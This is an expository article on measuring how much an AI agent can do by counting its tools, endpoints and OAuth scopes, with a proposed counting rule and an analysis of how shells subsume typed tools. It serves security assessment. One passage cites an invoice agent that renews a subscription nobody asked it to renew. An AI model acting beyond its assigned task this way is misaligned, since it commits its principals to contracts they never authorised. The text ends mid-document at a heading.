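# Counting Tools and Permission Scopes to Measure How Much an AI Agent Can Do

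## What is counted, and why counting is the usual method

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts on other software through tools. Before an organisation connects an agent to its systems, someone usually has to judge how much the agent will be able to do there. The common method is to count the agent's tools, the endpoints it can call, or the permission scopes it holds. These belong to different layers of software, and a count from one layer may be only weakly related to a count from another.

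### An assistant that answers tickets

Suppose a company handles customer requests in Zendesk, a support service that files each request as a numbered ticket. The company sets up an assistant to read new tickets and answer the simple ones. A customer complains that an invoice charged her twice.

A language model on its own only produces text, so the application around it offers it tools that let it act. A tool is a named function that the model can call, with a description and a set of arguments. Workato's *Zendesk Ticket Management MCP server*, the documentation for one commercial package, lists tools such as `get_ticket`, which fetches a ticket's details from its number, `search_tickets`, which takes keywords, and `list_ticket_comments`. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of a call. The model receives the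 tool definitions and produces a structured request, the application executes the request, and the result goes back to the model, where it can affect the next step. A support assistant would repeat these steps in a loop, calling `get_ticket` with the customer's ticket number, then fetching the earlier comments, and then perhaps calling a tool that posts a reply.

These are all typed tools, meaning that each does one defined job and accepts only arguments of a fixed form. An agent may also have a general-purpose tool, such as a shell or a code runner, whose input can express many actions.

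Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to agents. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines the host as the application that runs the agent. One host can run several clients, which handle its connections to servers. The assistant could get its ticket tools from one server and its calendar tools from another.

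Zendesk itself has an API (application programming interface), a set of requests that other programs may send to it, rather than tools in this sense. An operation is one thing a service lets a caller do, such as fetching a ticket, adding a comment or deleting a user, and it is usually one API method or endpoint. When the assistant calls `get_ticket`, the MCP server requests the matching operation from Zendesk. Tools and operations don't have to match one to one, and a single tool can cover several operations.

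Zendesk carries out the request only if it comes with a valid credential. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for giving access to an account without sharing the password, that credential is an access token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the token as a string that denotes a scope, a lifetime and other attributes of access. An OAuth scope is a label on the token that stands for a set of operations. The service that issues the token chooses the labels, and a token can carry several, each adding a further range of access. Zendesk's *Announcing more granular OAuth client scopes* lists `read` for reading all data, `write` for writing all data and `tickets:read` for viewing tickets. The set of scopes or permissions an agent holds at one time is its grant, and the set of operations the grant authorises is its footprint.

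Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, the manual of a company that hosts MCP servers, describes a single server with tools for tickets, users, organisations and help articles. Its token needs two scopes, `read` and `write`. For the same assistant, a reviewer could therefore count one server, two scopes or more than two tools.

### Action space, breadth and skill

The action space is the set of actions an agent can take in its environment. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write an agent as a tuple ⟨S, O, M, T, π⟩, where S is the set of states the environment can be in, O the observations, M the agent's memory, T the "action or tool space" and π the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses. At each step t the agent draws an action from T, given its current plan Z and memory M:

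A_t ~ π(A_t | Z_t, M_t)

Actions and tools form a single set in this notation, and the natural measure of a set's size is the number of its members.

Benchmark designers do measure an agent's action space by counting its tools. *MCPVerse* is a set of 250 tasks that a model must solve with real tools, and Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) present the size of its tool set as a main source of its difficulty. They collected 552 tools from 65 MCP servers and call the result an "unprecedentedly large action space". They compare it with earlier benchmarks by the largest number of tools each offers a model for a single task: 552 for *MCPVerse*, 37 for the next highest and 8 for the lowest. They also measure the action space in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and report more than 140,000.

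Counting tools and the tokens in their descriptions is a reasonable way to describe a benchmark's difficulty, because the descriptions have to fit into the model's input and the model has to pick the right tools. The counts are a weaker measure of what an agent can do. The token count depends on how wordy the descriptions are. A smaller setting of the benchmark has 218 tools in about 44,000 tokens, or roughly 200 tokens per tool, while the full set of 552 tools uses roughly 250 per tool. Lei and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can often meet the same request in several ways, which they cannot measure, so they score only the end result. This means that some of the tools overlap.

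An assessor wants to know the breadth of what an agent can do, meaning how many different things it can bring about, regardless of how many tools it uses. Counting every possible call would not measure this either. If the company has 50,000 tickets, `get_ticket` alone allows 50,000 different calls, and a tool that posts free text has no practical limit. The things to count are kinds of outcome, such as reading a ticket or posting a reply, at some fixed level of detail.

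Breadth is also separate from the model's skill. In the 218-tool setting, Claude-4-Sonnet, a leading model of 2025, scored 61.0 percent, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open-weight model, scored 22.8 percent with the same tools. Breadth comes from the tools, the credentials and the sandbox, which is the enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and secrets running code can reach. If the company swaps the model behind its ticket assistant for a stronger one, the assistant will probably do more with the access it already has, but its breadth will stay the same.

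Breadth also differs from permission in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The renewal is within the agent's breadth, since the vendor and the amount may both pass the payment system's checks, but nobody gave the agent the task of signing a new contract.

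### Why the first figure is a count

Tools and scopes take little effort to count. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers tools, requires every server that offers them to answer a `tools/list` request with the tools currently available to the client that asks. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. An assessor with a working connection can get the total in seconds. For scopes, the token record in Zendesk's *OAuth Tokens* includes an array of the token's valid scopes, and the array in the sample record has one entry, `read`. The consent record, which shows what a user agreed to when connecting the agent, contains the same kind of list.

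The assessor does not have to understand the items, either. Workato's package includes a tool called `get_ticket_status_transition_timestamp`, which adds one to the total whether or not the assessor knows what it returns. This helps when nobody has time to read the descriptions, and one census that Surapani and colleagues cite found 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories. The count is also easy to update. A server can notify its clients when its tool list changes, and the assessor can then request the list again and recount.

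Counts are easy to compare, because a reviewer can put them in a column and sort it, but the comparison can mislead. Composio, which sells ready-made connections for agents, offers 452 tools for the ticket service Zendesk. The documentation page *Zendesk MCP Server* describes a different product with eight. Judged by count, Composio's product has more than fifty times the reach. Some of that gap is real, because the eight tools only read, while Composio advertises creating tickets and replying to customers. A reviewer can't tell from the totals how much of the rest comes from dividing the same powers into more tools.

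Official and company checklists lead reviewers to make lists, and so to count. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends keeping a trusted registry of third-party components and restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. It also recommends "limiting the action space" where required, for instance with restricted APIs or a sandbox. OpenAI's checklist calls for an inventory of agents that records the systems and data each can reach and the actions each can take. Neither document calls for a total, but a reviewer can get one by counting the entries.

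The six agencies warn in their guidance that every individual component of an agentic system widens the attack surface, the places where an attacker might get in. This is a sound reason to keep tool lists short, and it could even seem to justify reporting that total, but a tool can add exposure without adding breadth. For example, a second ticket-search tool from an outside supplier gives an attacker another way in but gives the agent nothing new to do. In its guide, OpenAI asks organisations to go beyond a list of names and record the expected effect of each capability. It also points out that searching tickets and changing records carry different risks, even within one service.

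### Four tests for a measure of breadth

A figure that stands for breadth should pass four tests.

1. Repackaging the same powers must not change it. A developer who merges two tools into one has altered the interface and nothing else.
2. A redundant tool must add nothing. Tool A subsumes tool B if the agent can bring about through A, with the credentials and sandbox A has, everything it can bring about through B. Adding B to an agent that already has A should leave the figure alone.
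3. A new power must raise it.
4. Reading and writing must be distinguishable. A state-changing operation creates, alters or deletes something, and a reader of the figure should be able to tell an agent that has such operations from an agent that can only look.

Let P(T) be the set of things an agent can bring about with the tool set T, and let m(T) be the figure an assessor reports. The first test requires m(T) = m(T′) whenever P(T) = P(T′). The third requires m(T) < m(T′) whenever P(T′) contains everything in P(T) and something more. The second follows from the first, because a redundant tool leaves P(T) unchanged, but it is listed separately to catch a different habit, adding extra tools for convenience. The fourth adds a requirement that the other three don't cover, since a figure could track the size of P(T) perfectly and still lump reads and writes together.

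A plain count sets m(T) to the number of tools in T. For example, a ticket assistant might have three tools. `search_tickets` searches tickets by any field, including the person responsible, and returns the numbers and titles of those that match; `get_ticket` returns the full text of one ticket; and `reply_to_ticket` posts an answer. The table shows what happens to the count when a developer makes one change at a time.

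| Change to the three tools | Effect on powers | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge `search_tickets` and `get_ticket` into one tool with a mode argument | None | 3 → 2 | Fails test 1 |
| Add `list_my_tickets`, which returns numbers and titles of the assistant's own tickets | None | 3 → 4 | Fails test 2 |
| Add `delete_ticket` | Can now delete | 3 → 4 | Passes test 3 |
| Give `reply_to_ticket` an option to delete the ticket afterwards | Can now delete | 3 → 3 | Fails test 3 |
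| Replace `reply_to_ticket` with `get_user`, which only reads | Can no longer write | 3 → 3 | Fails test 4 |

So the count passes only the third test, and only when the new power is added as a new item. Real tool lists have the same problem. Workato's package has a `list_tickets` tool with structured filters, as well as `list_my_tickets`, `list_unassigned_tickets` and `list_overdue_tickets`. If the filters cover assignment and deadlines, the last three tools raise the count by three without adding to the agent's breadth. OpenAI warns of a case like the deletion option in the fourth row, in which a connector that only reads today may gain a write action in an update. It advises treating changes to a tool's schema as relevant to security, but an assessor who tracks only the number of tools would miss such a change.

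Counting scopes measures an agent's access no better than counting tools does. A Zendesk token with the `read` scope can already view tickets, so adding `tickets:read` doubles the count without extending access. Replacing `tickets:read` with `read` opens up all the data in the account but leaves the count at one, and so does replacing `read` with `write`. The count can even fall to zero when access is at its maximum. In *Zendesk OAuth Scopes for Salto*, a help page for a product that connects to Zendesk, Davidovich recommends granting full access to all resources by leaving the scope field empty.

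## Making the tool list: what counts as one tool

A plain count of tools fails most of the tests for a measure of breadth, but an assessor still needs a complete list of an agent's tools to work out a better measure. Two careful assessors can list very different numbers of tools for the same agent, because "one tool" can mean several things.

### Servers, tools, endpoints and modes

An assessor has to decide what counts as one tool before counting. Block, a payments company that has built more than 60 MCP servers, describes one for Linear, a service for tracking software projects. An early version had more than 30 tools, such as `get_issue_labels`. Block then grouped related tools. The new `get_issue_info` tool has an argument called `info_category`, which takes seven values: an issue's details, comments, labels, subscribers, parent, children or branch name. An assessor could count `get_issue_info`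 as one tool or count its seven modes separately.

Servers are the quickest unit to count, and a security team may well approve software one server at a time. But servers vary greatly in size. Cloudflare, which runs network and hosting services for websites, offers one server that covers its full API, so it describes its six servers for particular products as optional. An agent connected to all of them has seven servers instead of one.

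Tools are what the model receives, and two people who send `tools/list` with the same connection and settings should get the same tool names. The drawback is that the developer decides where one tool ends and the next begins.

Endpoints are closer to operations, and they stay the same when a developer repackages the tools. To count them, the assessor needs the service's API documentation and has to work out which endpoints each tool calls. The method also misses anything that happens on the agent's own machine, since a tool that edits a local file may call no endpoint.

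When several tools are merged into one, the assessor can still count their separate functions by counting modes, as long as the argument accepts a fixed list of values. The assessor also has to leave out values that only filter the results. If `search_tickets` takes a status of `open` or `closed`, it still only searches tickets. The values of `info_category` count as modes because each returns a different kind of information.

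The tool is the most practical starting unit because it's the one an assessor can check against a machine-readable list. The assessor can then split a tool into modes where its schema allows, and note its endpoints next to it.

### Two studies of source code

Two studies from 2026 counted the tools of coding agents (systems that read and change software projects) by reading the agents' source code. One of them, *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), examined the July versions of eleven systems. The counts range from a single shell tool in mini-SWE-agent, a research baseline of about 100 lines, to 109 or more tools in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that works across messaging services. Despite having more tools, OpenClaw has less built-in ability to edit code than mini-SWE-agent. It has no code-editing tool of its own and passes coding tasks to other agents through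 plugins, whereas mini-SWE-agent edits files with ordinary shell commands.

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, April 2026) examines 13 open-source systems. The counts range from 0 for Aider, a command-line coding assistant, to 37 kinds of action for Moatless Tools. Six systems appear in both studies.

| System | April 2026 study | July 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | 0 | 13 edit formats |
| mini-SWE-agent | 1 | 1 |
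| OpenHands | 9+ | 25+ |
| Gemini CLI | 17+ | 35+ |
| OpenCode | 18+ | 17 |
| Codex CLI | about 20+ | 25–30 |

The studies give the same total only for mini-SWE-agent. Part of the gap for the other agents probably comes from new versions, since these products change quickly and the OpenHands developers restructured theirs in mid-2026. Part of it comes from the counting method, because Barbaste and colleagues put tools and edit formats on a single scale, while Rombaut counts only what the model can call. The totals alone don't show how much of the difference for OpenHands or Gemini CLI comes from added tools and how much from the counting method.

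Rombaut noticed the problem after a trial on two agents and reports two figures for each system. The registration count includes every separately registered tool shown to the model. The capability category count groups tools by what they do, such as reading, searching, editing, executing and validating. Moatless Tools has separate actions for finding a class, a function and a code snippet, along with several other kinds of search, and all of them fall into the search category. The systems look much more alike when counted by category. Rombaut found that every system that lets the model choose its own actions can read, search, edit and execute, however many tools it has.

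Categories are a better basis for comparing agents than raw totals, but they need a convention too. Rombaut writes that mini-SWE-agent's shell covers all four of the main categories, yet the published table lists it only under executing. The table lists AutoCodeRover, whose eight tools can only search and read code, under two categories. Counting the categories listed for each agent would rank the read-only tool set above the shell. The assessor has to decide in advance whether to count a general-purpose tool under every category it covers.

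### How an agent with no tools edits files

Aider edits files even though its model has no tools to call. The user chooses the files, and Aider puts their contents into the model's input. The model then writes its proposed changes as text in an agreed format. In one format, it writes the lines to find and then their replacements. Aider parses this text, finds the old lines in the file and replaces them with the new ones. It then runs checks and tests, and if they fail, it sends the errors back to the model to try again, up to a set limit.

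Other agents do almost the same thing through a tool. Several of them share an editing tool that takes two arguments, `old_str` and `new_str`, and replaces the first with the second. The model supplies the same information in both designs and the file changes in the same way, but only the tool version adds to the count.

A measure of breadth should count the 13 formats listed for Aider as one entry, for editing files. Most of the formats are different ways of writing down an edit, and Aider picks one to suit the model because some models handle one layout better than another.

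Agentless, another system in Rombaut's study, has the opposite arrangement. In one configuration, its model calls an editing tool and is always told that the edit succeeded, whatever it sent, although the file has not changed yet. The program collects the calls and applies the edits afterwards, so the tool serves to get structured text out of the model. An assessor who reads only the tool list would get Agentless roughly right by luck and miss Aider's editing. It is safer to ask which parts of the model's output the surrounding program acts on.

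### Default settings and full catalogues

Many products contain more tools than they show the model. Pi, a deliberately small coding agent, has seven tools and shows four by default. SWE-agent has 35 tools, spread over 15 bundles, and loads three tools by default. Hermes, a personal assistant and coding agent, registers 69 tools but shows a different selection on each platform, such as Slack or the command line.

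The default list shows which tools the model is given on an ordinary run, so it is the better guide to cost and to the mistakes a model makes when choosing tools. The full catalogue shows what the product could do after a change of settings, which matters to a reviewer who approves a product once and doesn't check the settings again. However, the catalogue overstates what a particular installation can do. If a company runs SWE-agent with its three default tools, the other 32 are not available to the agent.

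A hidden tool counts if the agent can make it available without a person's help. GitHub cut the number of tools that its Copilot assistant starts with in the VS Code editor from about 40 to 13. It put the rest into four groups, for notebooks, web interaction, workspaces and testing, which the model can open when it needs them. GitHub says it wanted to avoid restricting what the agent can do. The model now starts with 17 entries, the 13 tools and four groups, but all 40 or so tools count because it can still reach them without asking anyone. SWE-agent's other 32 tools don't count, because a person has to change the configuration first.

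The same test covers agents that give the model different tools at different steps. Prometheus has 17 tools and gives the model between one and 12 of them at each step. The step that edits files has five, and the step that verifies a fix can only run commands. Restricting the tools limits what can go wrong within a step, but the agent can use all 17 over a whole task, so an assessor who looked at only one step would undercount.

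The choice of model can change the tool list. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode gives OpenAI's GPT models a patch tool instead of the separate edit and write tools that other models get. A tool count for OpenCode is therefore incomplete without the name of the model.

### Tools that appear during a run

Some agents load tool descriptions only when the model looks for them. Claude Code has 43 tools but initially loads only a core subset and a search tool for finding the others. By default, Codex CLI does the same for tools from MCP servers. Because the model can reach these tools by itself, the assessor should count them as though they were visible from the start.

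Hermes shows why the visible list is a poor substitute. If the descriptions of its plugin and MCP tools would take up more than 10 percent of the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, Hermes instead lists three tools that search for, describe and call the others. Suppose an agent has 40 plugin tools, just under the threshold, and its owner connects a server with five more, which pushes it over. The agent can now use 45 plugin tools, but the number of plugin entries in the model's list has dropped from 40 to three.

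Plugins and new servers can also change the list halfway through a task. Codex CLI rebuilds its tool list every time it sends a request to the model, and Cline, another coding agent, can connect and disconnect MCP servers while it runs. A count therefore describes the list only at the moment it was taken. If only a person can extend the agent, the assessor just needs to date the list and repeat the count after each change. If the agent can install plugins or connect servers without a person's approval, no finite number describes its tools properly, and the assessor should record the list as open.

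A program that an agent writes and runs through its own shell can't do anything the shell couldn't already do, so it doesn't need its own line in the tool list. Skills, which are files of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of job, usually don't need one either. Barbaste and colleagues report that Hermes writes its own skills. A skill may make the agent much better at a task, but instructions alone don't give it access to anything new, whereas a plugin that comes with its own credential does.

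### Two tools for more than 2,500 endpoints

Cloudflare's API server shows that a tool count can greatly understate what an agent can do. The API has more than 2,500 endpoints, covering services from website addresses to firewalls. *Code Mode*, Carey's announcement of the server for the company, explains that the server offers all of them through two tools, `search` and `execute`. Each tool takes one argument, a piece of JavaScript code.

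In Carey's example, a user asks an agent to protect a website from attacks that flood it with traffic. The model writes code for `search` that filters Cloudflare's machine-readable description of its API and gets back ten endpoints for firewall packages and rules. It then looks up the details of one. Next it writes code for `execute`, which sends requests to the API with the user's authorisation. Each request names a method and a path, such as a `GET` request to list the existing rules. To create a rule, the model would use the same tool but write `POST` and add the new rule's contents. The example takes four tool calls, from the first search to fetching the current protection settings.

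Cloudflare calculates that an equivalent server with one tool per endpoint would have 2,594 tools, and that their descriptions would take up about 1.17 million tokens (around 450 per tool), more than most models can read at once. Leaving out every optional argument would reduce the total to about 244,000 tokens. The two-tool version needs about 1,000, however many endpoints the API has.

When Cloudflare adds a product, the agent can find and call the product's endpoints through the two existing tools, without new tool definitions. An assessor who counted the tools every month would get two each time, even though the agent could call more endpoints.

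Cloudflare has also added a tool without increasing the number of API endpoints an agent can reach. Its current documentation lists a third tool, `docs`, which searches the company's developer documentation. The new tool lets an agent read help pages, though Carey's announcement had already suggested getting these from a separate documentation server or from the web. The comparison table in the documentation still gives the number of tools as two.

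A complete answer needs both numbers, two for the interface and 2,594 for the API. The API number is an upper limit for a particular agent, because the user chooses which permissions to grant when connecting it.

### Meeting a cap by merging

Cloudflare never offered the 2,594-tool server that it uses for comparison, but Microsoft offers both versions of its own. *Announcing Azure MCP Server 2.0 Stable Release for Self-Hosted Agentic Cloud Automation* (2026) lists 276 tools across 57 services for the server for Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. A start-up setting determines how many of them the model sees. According to Microsoft's *Azure MCP Server concepts*, one mode shows every tool separately, the default mode shows one tool per service, and a "consolidated" mode groups related operations by what a user might want. Another mode shows a single tool named `azure`, which passes each request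 on to the right operation, so an assessor can count the same server as 276 tools or as one.

Copilot in VS Code accepts at most 128 tools per request. The default groups tools by service to stay under that limit, according to Microsoft's command guide, in the copy on Glama's *azmcp commands*. Microsoft recommends the consolidated mode for the same reason and says it keeps the full functionality. The limit has therefore changed how the tools are grouped without changing what an agent can do with them.

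Even without a limit, developers have good reason to merge tools, because long lists take up space in the model's input and can make it choose tools badly. Barbaste and colleagues note that Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, advises developers to combine tools into a few well-chosen ones. Schmid (2026), in *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, went further and rebuilt a coding agent with only a shell and a media viewer, and it completed about as many tasks as before.

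Merging tools can increase what an agent can do. After grouping its Linear tools, Block replaced them with two, `execute_readonly_query` and `execute_mutation_query`. Each accepts a request in GraphQL, a language in which the caller specifies the data or change it wants. The 30 or more original tools were mostly fixed GraphQL queries, and anything more complicated might have needed another tool. The two new tools accept queries that nobody wrote in advance, so they probably allow more than the original tools did. Block's calendar server changed in a similar way. Its first version had tools for listing calendars and events, looking up a time zone and finding free slots, but it could not answer how many meetings someone had last month. Block later replaced these tools with a single tool that runs database queries, which can also answer that question.

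If a company capped its agents at, say, 50 tools, a team with the full Azure list could comply by switching to the single-tool mode, and its agent could still do everything it did before. A cap can still do some good, because a team may respond by removing tools. Microsoft's documentation has an example configuration that loads only three, for listing subscriptions, listing resource groups and looking up a storage account. An agent with those three tools can do far less than one with the single `azure` tool, even though its tool count is three times as high.

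### A counting rule

The following rule gives two assessors the same list, provided that they have the same access to the agent and its documentation.

1. Record the date, product version, model, platform and settings. The list is valid only for that combination.
2. Enter every registered tool once, under its server and name. Take the names from each server's answer to `tools/list`, and take built-in tools from the application's configuration or source code.
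3. Add every tool that the agent can reach without a person changing the setup. This includes tools that load on demand, tools from other stages of a task and the tools of any agent it can pass work to. Leave out tools that a person has to switch on, and give their number separately.
4. Delete entries that only find, describe or call other tools on the list.
5. Add a line for each kind of action that the application takes on the basis of the model's plain text, such as editing a file.
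6. Look for arguments with a fixed list of values, either in the schema or in the documentation. If the values change what kind of thing the tool returns or alters, replace the tool with one line per value. Treat a documented list of commands in the same way.
7. If a tool takes code, commands or queries that can express many different actions, keep it as one line and mark it as general-purpose. Note the number of endpoints behind it, where known, but don't add that number to the total.
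8. Mark the list as open if the agent can install plugins or connect servers by itself. Don't add lines for programs that it writes and runs through a tool already on the list.

Redundant tools stay on the list for now, because whether one tool makes another redundant depends on the credentials and the sandbox.

| System | Plain tool count | Lines under the rule | Notes to report with the total |
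|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 0 | 1 | Edits files from parsed text |
| mini-SWE-agent | 1 | 1 | General-purpose |
| Azure server in single-tool mode, April 2026 | 1 | 276 | Mark any tools that accept free-form queries or commands |
| Cloudflare API server | 3 | 3 | `execute` is general-purpose, with up to 2,594 endpoints |

The rule fully corrects the Azure figure because Microsoft publishes the operations behind the single tool, but it can't do the same for a shell. Aider and mini-SWE-agent each have one line in the tool list, although Aider can only propose edits and mini-SWE-agent can run any command its sandbox allows. An assessor should therefore never report the total without the notes.

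## Finding the tools that can do the work of many others

The counting rule leaves redundant tools on the list. A coding agent with a shell and six file tools has seven entries, even if the shell can do everything the file tools do. To measure breadth, an assessor has to find the tools that can replace others and remove the redundant entries.

### What makes a tool redundant

Let E(A) be the set of outcomes an agent can reach through tool A, with the credentials and sandbox A has. Tool A subsumes tool B when

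E(B) ⊆ E(A)

Each set contains kinds of outcome, not individual calls. Speed, price and convenience don't affect whether one tool subsumes another. A shell that needs ten lines of code to do what a typed tool does in one call still subsumes the typed tool.

The sets depend on credentials and the sandbox, so the same shell can subsume a tool in one installation and not in another. Two tools can also subsume each other, as two shells in the same sandbox do, and an assessor who removed both would leave their power out of the count entirely.

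A tool can be redundant even when no single tool subsumes it. For example, `close_with_reply`, which posts an answer and closes the ticket, adds nothing for an agent that already has separate tools for replying and closing. In the notation of the four tests, a tool B in the set T is redundant if removing B leaves P(T) unchanged.

### How to strike out entries

An assessor can work through the list as follows.

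1. Mark every tool that accepts code, commands, queries, web addresses or instructions for operating a screen. These are the candidates for subsuming other tools.
2. For each candidate, write down what its input can express in this installation: the programs it can run, the files and networks it can reach, and the accounts it can use.
3. For each typed tool, write down its outcomes and the service and account it acts on. It helps to sort the outcomes by effect class, a coarse kind of outcome such as writing a file or sending a message.
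4. For each outcome, look for an input to the candidate that produces it, and try that input on test data where possible.
5. Strike out the typed tool if the candidate can produce all its outcomes. If the candidate can produce only some, keep the tool.
6. When entries cover each other, keep whichever describe the agent's powers more exactly.
7. Next to each struck-out tool, write the conditions that made it redundant, such as network access, and restore the entry if they change.

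The first step is to read each tool's arguments, because labels such as "general-purpose" are unreliable. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of public MCP tools, used a language model to label tools as narrow-purpose or general-purpose. Six experts labelled 100 servers each and agreed with the model 72 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.3. The study also gave every tool on a server the same label, which would hide a general-purpose tool among typed ones.

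*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested a server with 83 typed tools for ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage IT requests. One of the tools accepts code and runs it on ServiceNow's servers, and on 12 tasks the agent used it to reach data that no other tool exposed.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small coding agent with eight main tools, one of which is a shell. The table goes through the other seven to show how striking out tools works.

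| Typed tool | Outcome | A way to do it in the shell | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | Reads a file | `cat` | Yes |
| `write_file` | Creates or overwrites a file | Send a command's output to the file | Yes |
| `edit_file` | Replaces text in a file | `sed` or a short script | Yes |
| `list_files` | Lists a folder | `ls` | Yes |
| `glob_files` | Finds files by name | `find` | Yes |
| `grep_text` | Searches inside files | `grep` | Yes |
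| `web_fetch` | Fetches a web page | `curl` | Only if the shell can reach the web |

The list shrinks from eight entries to one if the shell has network access, and to two if it doesn't. The struck-out tools may still be worth having. Fan and colleagues' file tools won't overwrite a file the agent hasn't read, and they check Python code for mistakes after an edit. These checks can prevent accidents, but they don't limit what an agent with a shell can do.

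### Why a shell covers so much

A shell interprets a line of text as commands and runs them. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a shell, distinguishes the shell from the terminal, which carries text in and out, and from the command-line programs that the shell starts. The survey lists editing files, reading logs, installing software and reaching remote systems among the things an agent can do with a terminal.

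A shell can do the work of many other tools partly because it can run any installed program that its sandbox allows, whereas a typed tool offers only the functions its developer chose. The first word of a shell command usually names the program and the rest are its arguments, so `ls reports` runs the program `ls` to list the files in the folder `reports`.

A shell can also join programs together, using the character `|` to pass one program's output to the next. If the company has exported its tickets to a file, `grep open tickets.csv | wc -l` picks out the lines containing "open" and counts them, so nobody has to build a tool for counting open tickets. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, found that about 95 percent of the calls their shell-only agents made combined commands or used similar features, such as loops.

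When no installed program does the job, the agent can write one by saving code in a file and running it. If the sandbox allows downloads, it can also install packages that other people have written.

Finally, a shell can call network services through `curl`, a common program that sends a web request and prints the reply. To do the work of `get_ticket`, the agent would use `curl` to send the ticket service a `GET` request with an access token, much as the MCP server does. In Bechard and colleagues' ServiceNow tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 97.3 percent of the shell agent's tool calls were `curl` commands. They argue that banning `curl` would achieve little because the agent could send the same request from a short script.

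If an agent has a shell, the number of other tools may matter very little. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) reports one coding session in which the 43 tools visible at the start already covered every effect class of the full set of 143, according to the agent's own classification.

### Why counting possible calls doesn't work

One could try to measure a general-purpose tool by counting the inputs it accepts. Suppose `set_ticket_status` sets any one of 1,000 tickets to open or closed. It accepts 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 different calls. A shell accepts text, and there are 95 printable characters in the basic English set, including the space. The number of different 20-character lines is therefore

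95^20 ≈ 3.6 × 10^39

By this measure, the shell is about 1.8 × 10^36 times as broad as the status tool. But most of the lines counted are gibberish that would produce an error, and many of the rest have the same effect as each other. For instance, `ls` lists the same files whether one space follows it or ten.

The method would still fail if we left out the gibberish. Suppose another tool, `add_comment`, posts a 20-character comment on any of the 1,000 tickets. It accepts 1,000 × 95^20 calls, or about 3.6 × 10^42, and nearly all of them would work because a comment can contain any text. A tool that can only comment on tickets would count as a thousand times broader than the shell. Allowing one more character would multiply its score by 95 without letting the agent achieve any new kind of outcome.

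### Code runners, browsers and web-request tools

A code runner executes programs in a language such as Python. An unrestricted one can do about as much as a shell, because Python code can handle files, send web requests and start other programs, including a shell. A shell can also start Python. If both run in the same sandbox with the same credentials, each can do the other's work, so the assessor keeps only one.

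*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed CodeAct, a design in which the model writes every action as Python code instead of choosing from a list of tools. The paper calls this a "unified action space", in which the model can use existing Python packages instead of tools that developers write by hand. It compares code with two common formats for tool calls, JSON (a structured data format) and plain text in a set form, across 17 models. On 82 tasks, most of which needed several tools, the best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4 percent with code, 53.7 percent with text and 52.4 percent with JSON. Each group of tasks came with its own hand-made tools, so the gain probably came from using loops and passing one tool's result to another rather than from having a wider range of tools.

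Some code runners can act only through a fixed set of tools. Mak and colleagues tested programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes Python that can call typed tools as functions. The code has no shell or other way to act. It can update 100 tickets in one run, but the agent could have made the same changes by calling the tools one at a time. Since the runner and the typed tools can each do everything the other can, the assessor should strike out the runner and keep the typed tools. Keeping only the runner would leave one entry that doesn't show what the agent can do.

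A browser lets an agent do whatever a person could do on the websites it can open, using the accounts it is signed in to. A browser often appears as many entries in a tool list. The browser that Bechard and colleagues tested has 21 tools, for actions such as clicking, typing, taking screenshots and switching tabs. An assessor can treat these as one general-purpose entry because they are all parts of the same capability.

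Two functions in ServiceNow show what to check before assuming that a shell can do everything a browser can. One lets an administrator act as another user, which takes two clicks in the browser. Browser agents completed an average of 95 percent of these tasks across four models, while shell agents completed none. ServiceNow tracks the switch through browser cookies, and none of the shell agents worked out how to capture and resend them. A shell can do that, so it can perform this function even though every attempt failed. The other function is a drag-and-drop editor for automated workflows. ServiceNow's public API offers no way to build these workflows, so Bechard and colleagues call this a genuine gap in what the shell agent can do. The agent could build them if the sandbox let it install a browser and control it from the shell.

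A generic web-request tool can send any request to a service's API. Bechard and colleagues built one, `api_call`, which takes a method, a path, a query and a body. They tested it on 729 tasks across ServiceNow, the code-hosting service GitLab and ERPNext, a system for running a business. With Sonnet 4.6, agents using `api_call` completed 73.5 percent of the tasks, about the same as the 72.7 percent completed by agents using the shell. Agents with the typed tools for each platform completed 32.9 percent, partly because 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, including every order from the service catalogue, had no typed tool built for the job. Where a suitable tool existed, it often let the agent set only a few of the fields the API accepts.

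`api_call` can do the work of typed tools that make ordinary requests to the same service with the same account. A shell with the same credentials can do the work of `api_call`, but the reverse isn't true because `api_call` can't access local files, works with only one service at a time and can't make some kinds of request, such as certain file uploads.

Even a typed tool can do the work of many others if one of its arguments is broad. The ERPNext server has only seven tools, but three of them read, create and update records of any type. With Sonnet 4.6, the seven tools were enough for 55.6 percent of the ERPNext tasks, while the 83 ServiceNow tools were enough for 11.5 percent of the ServiceNow tasks. The tasks differ, so this comparison is rough. None of the seven ERPNext tools can delete a record, which ruled out ten of the 207 ERPNext tasks.

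### Sixty typed tools against one shell

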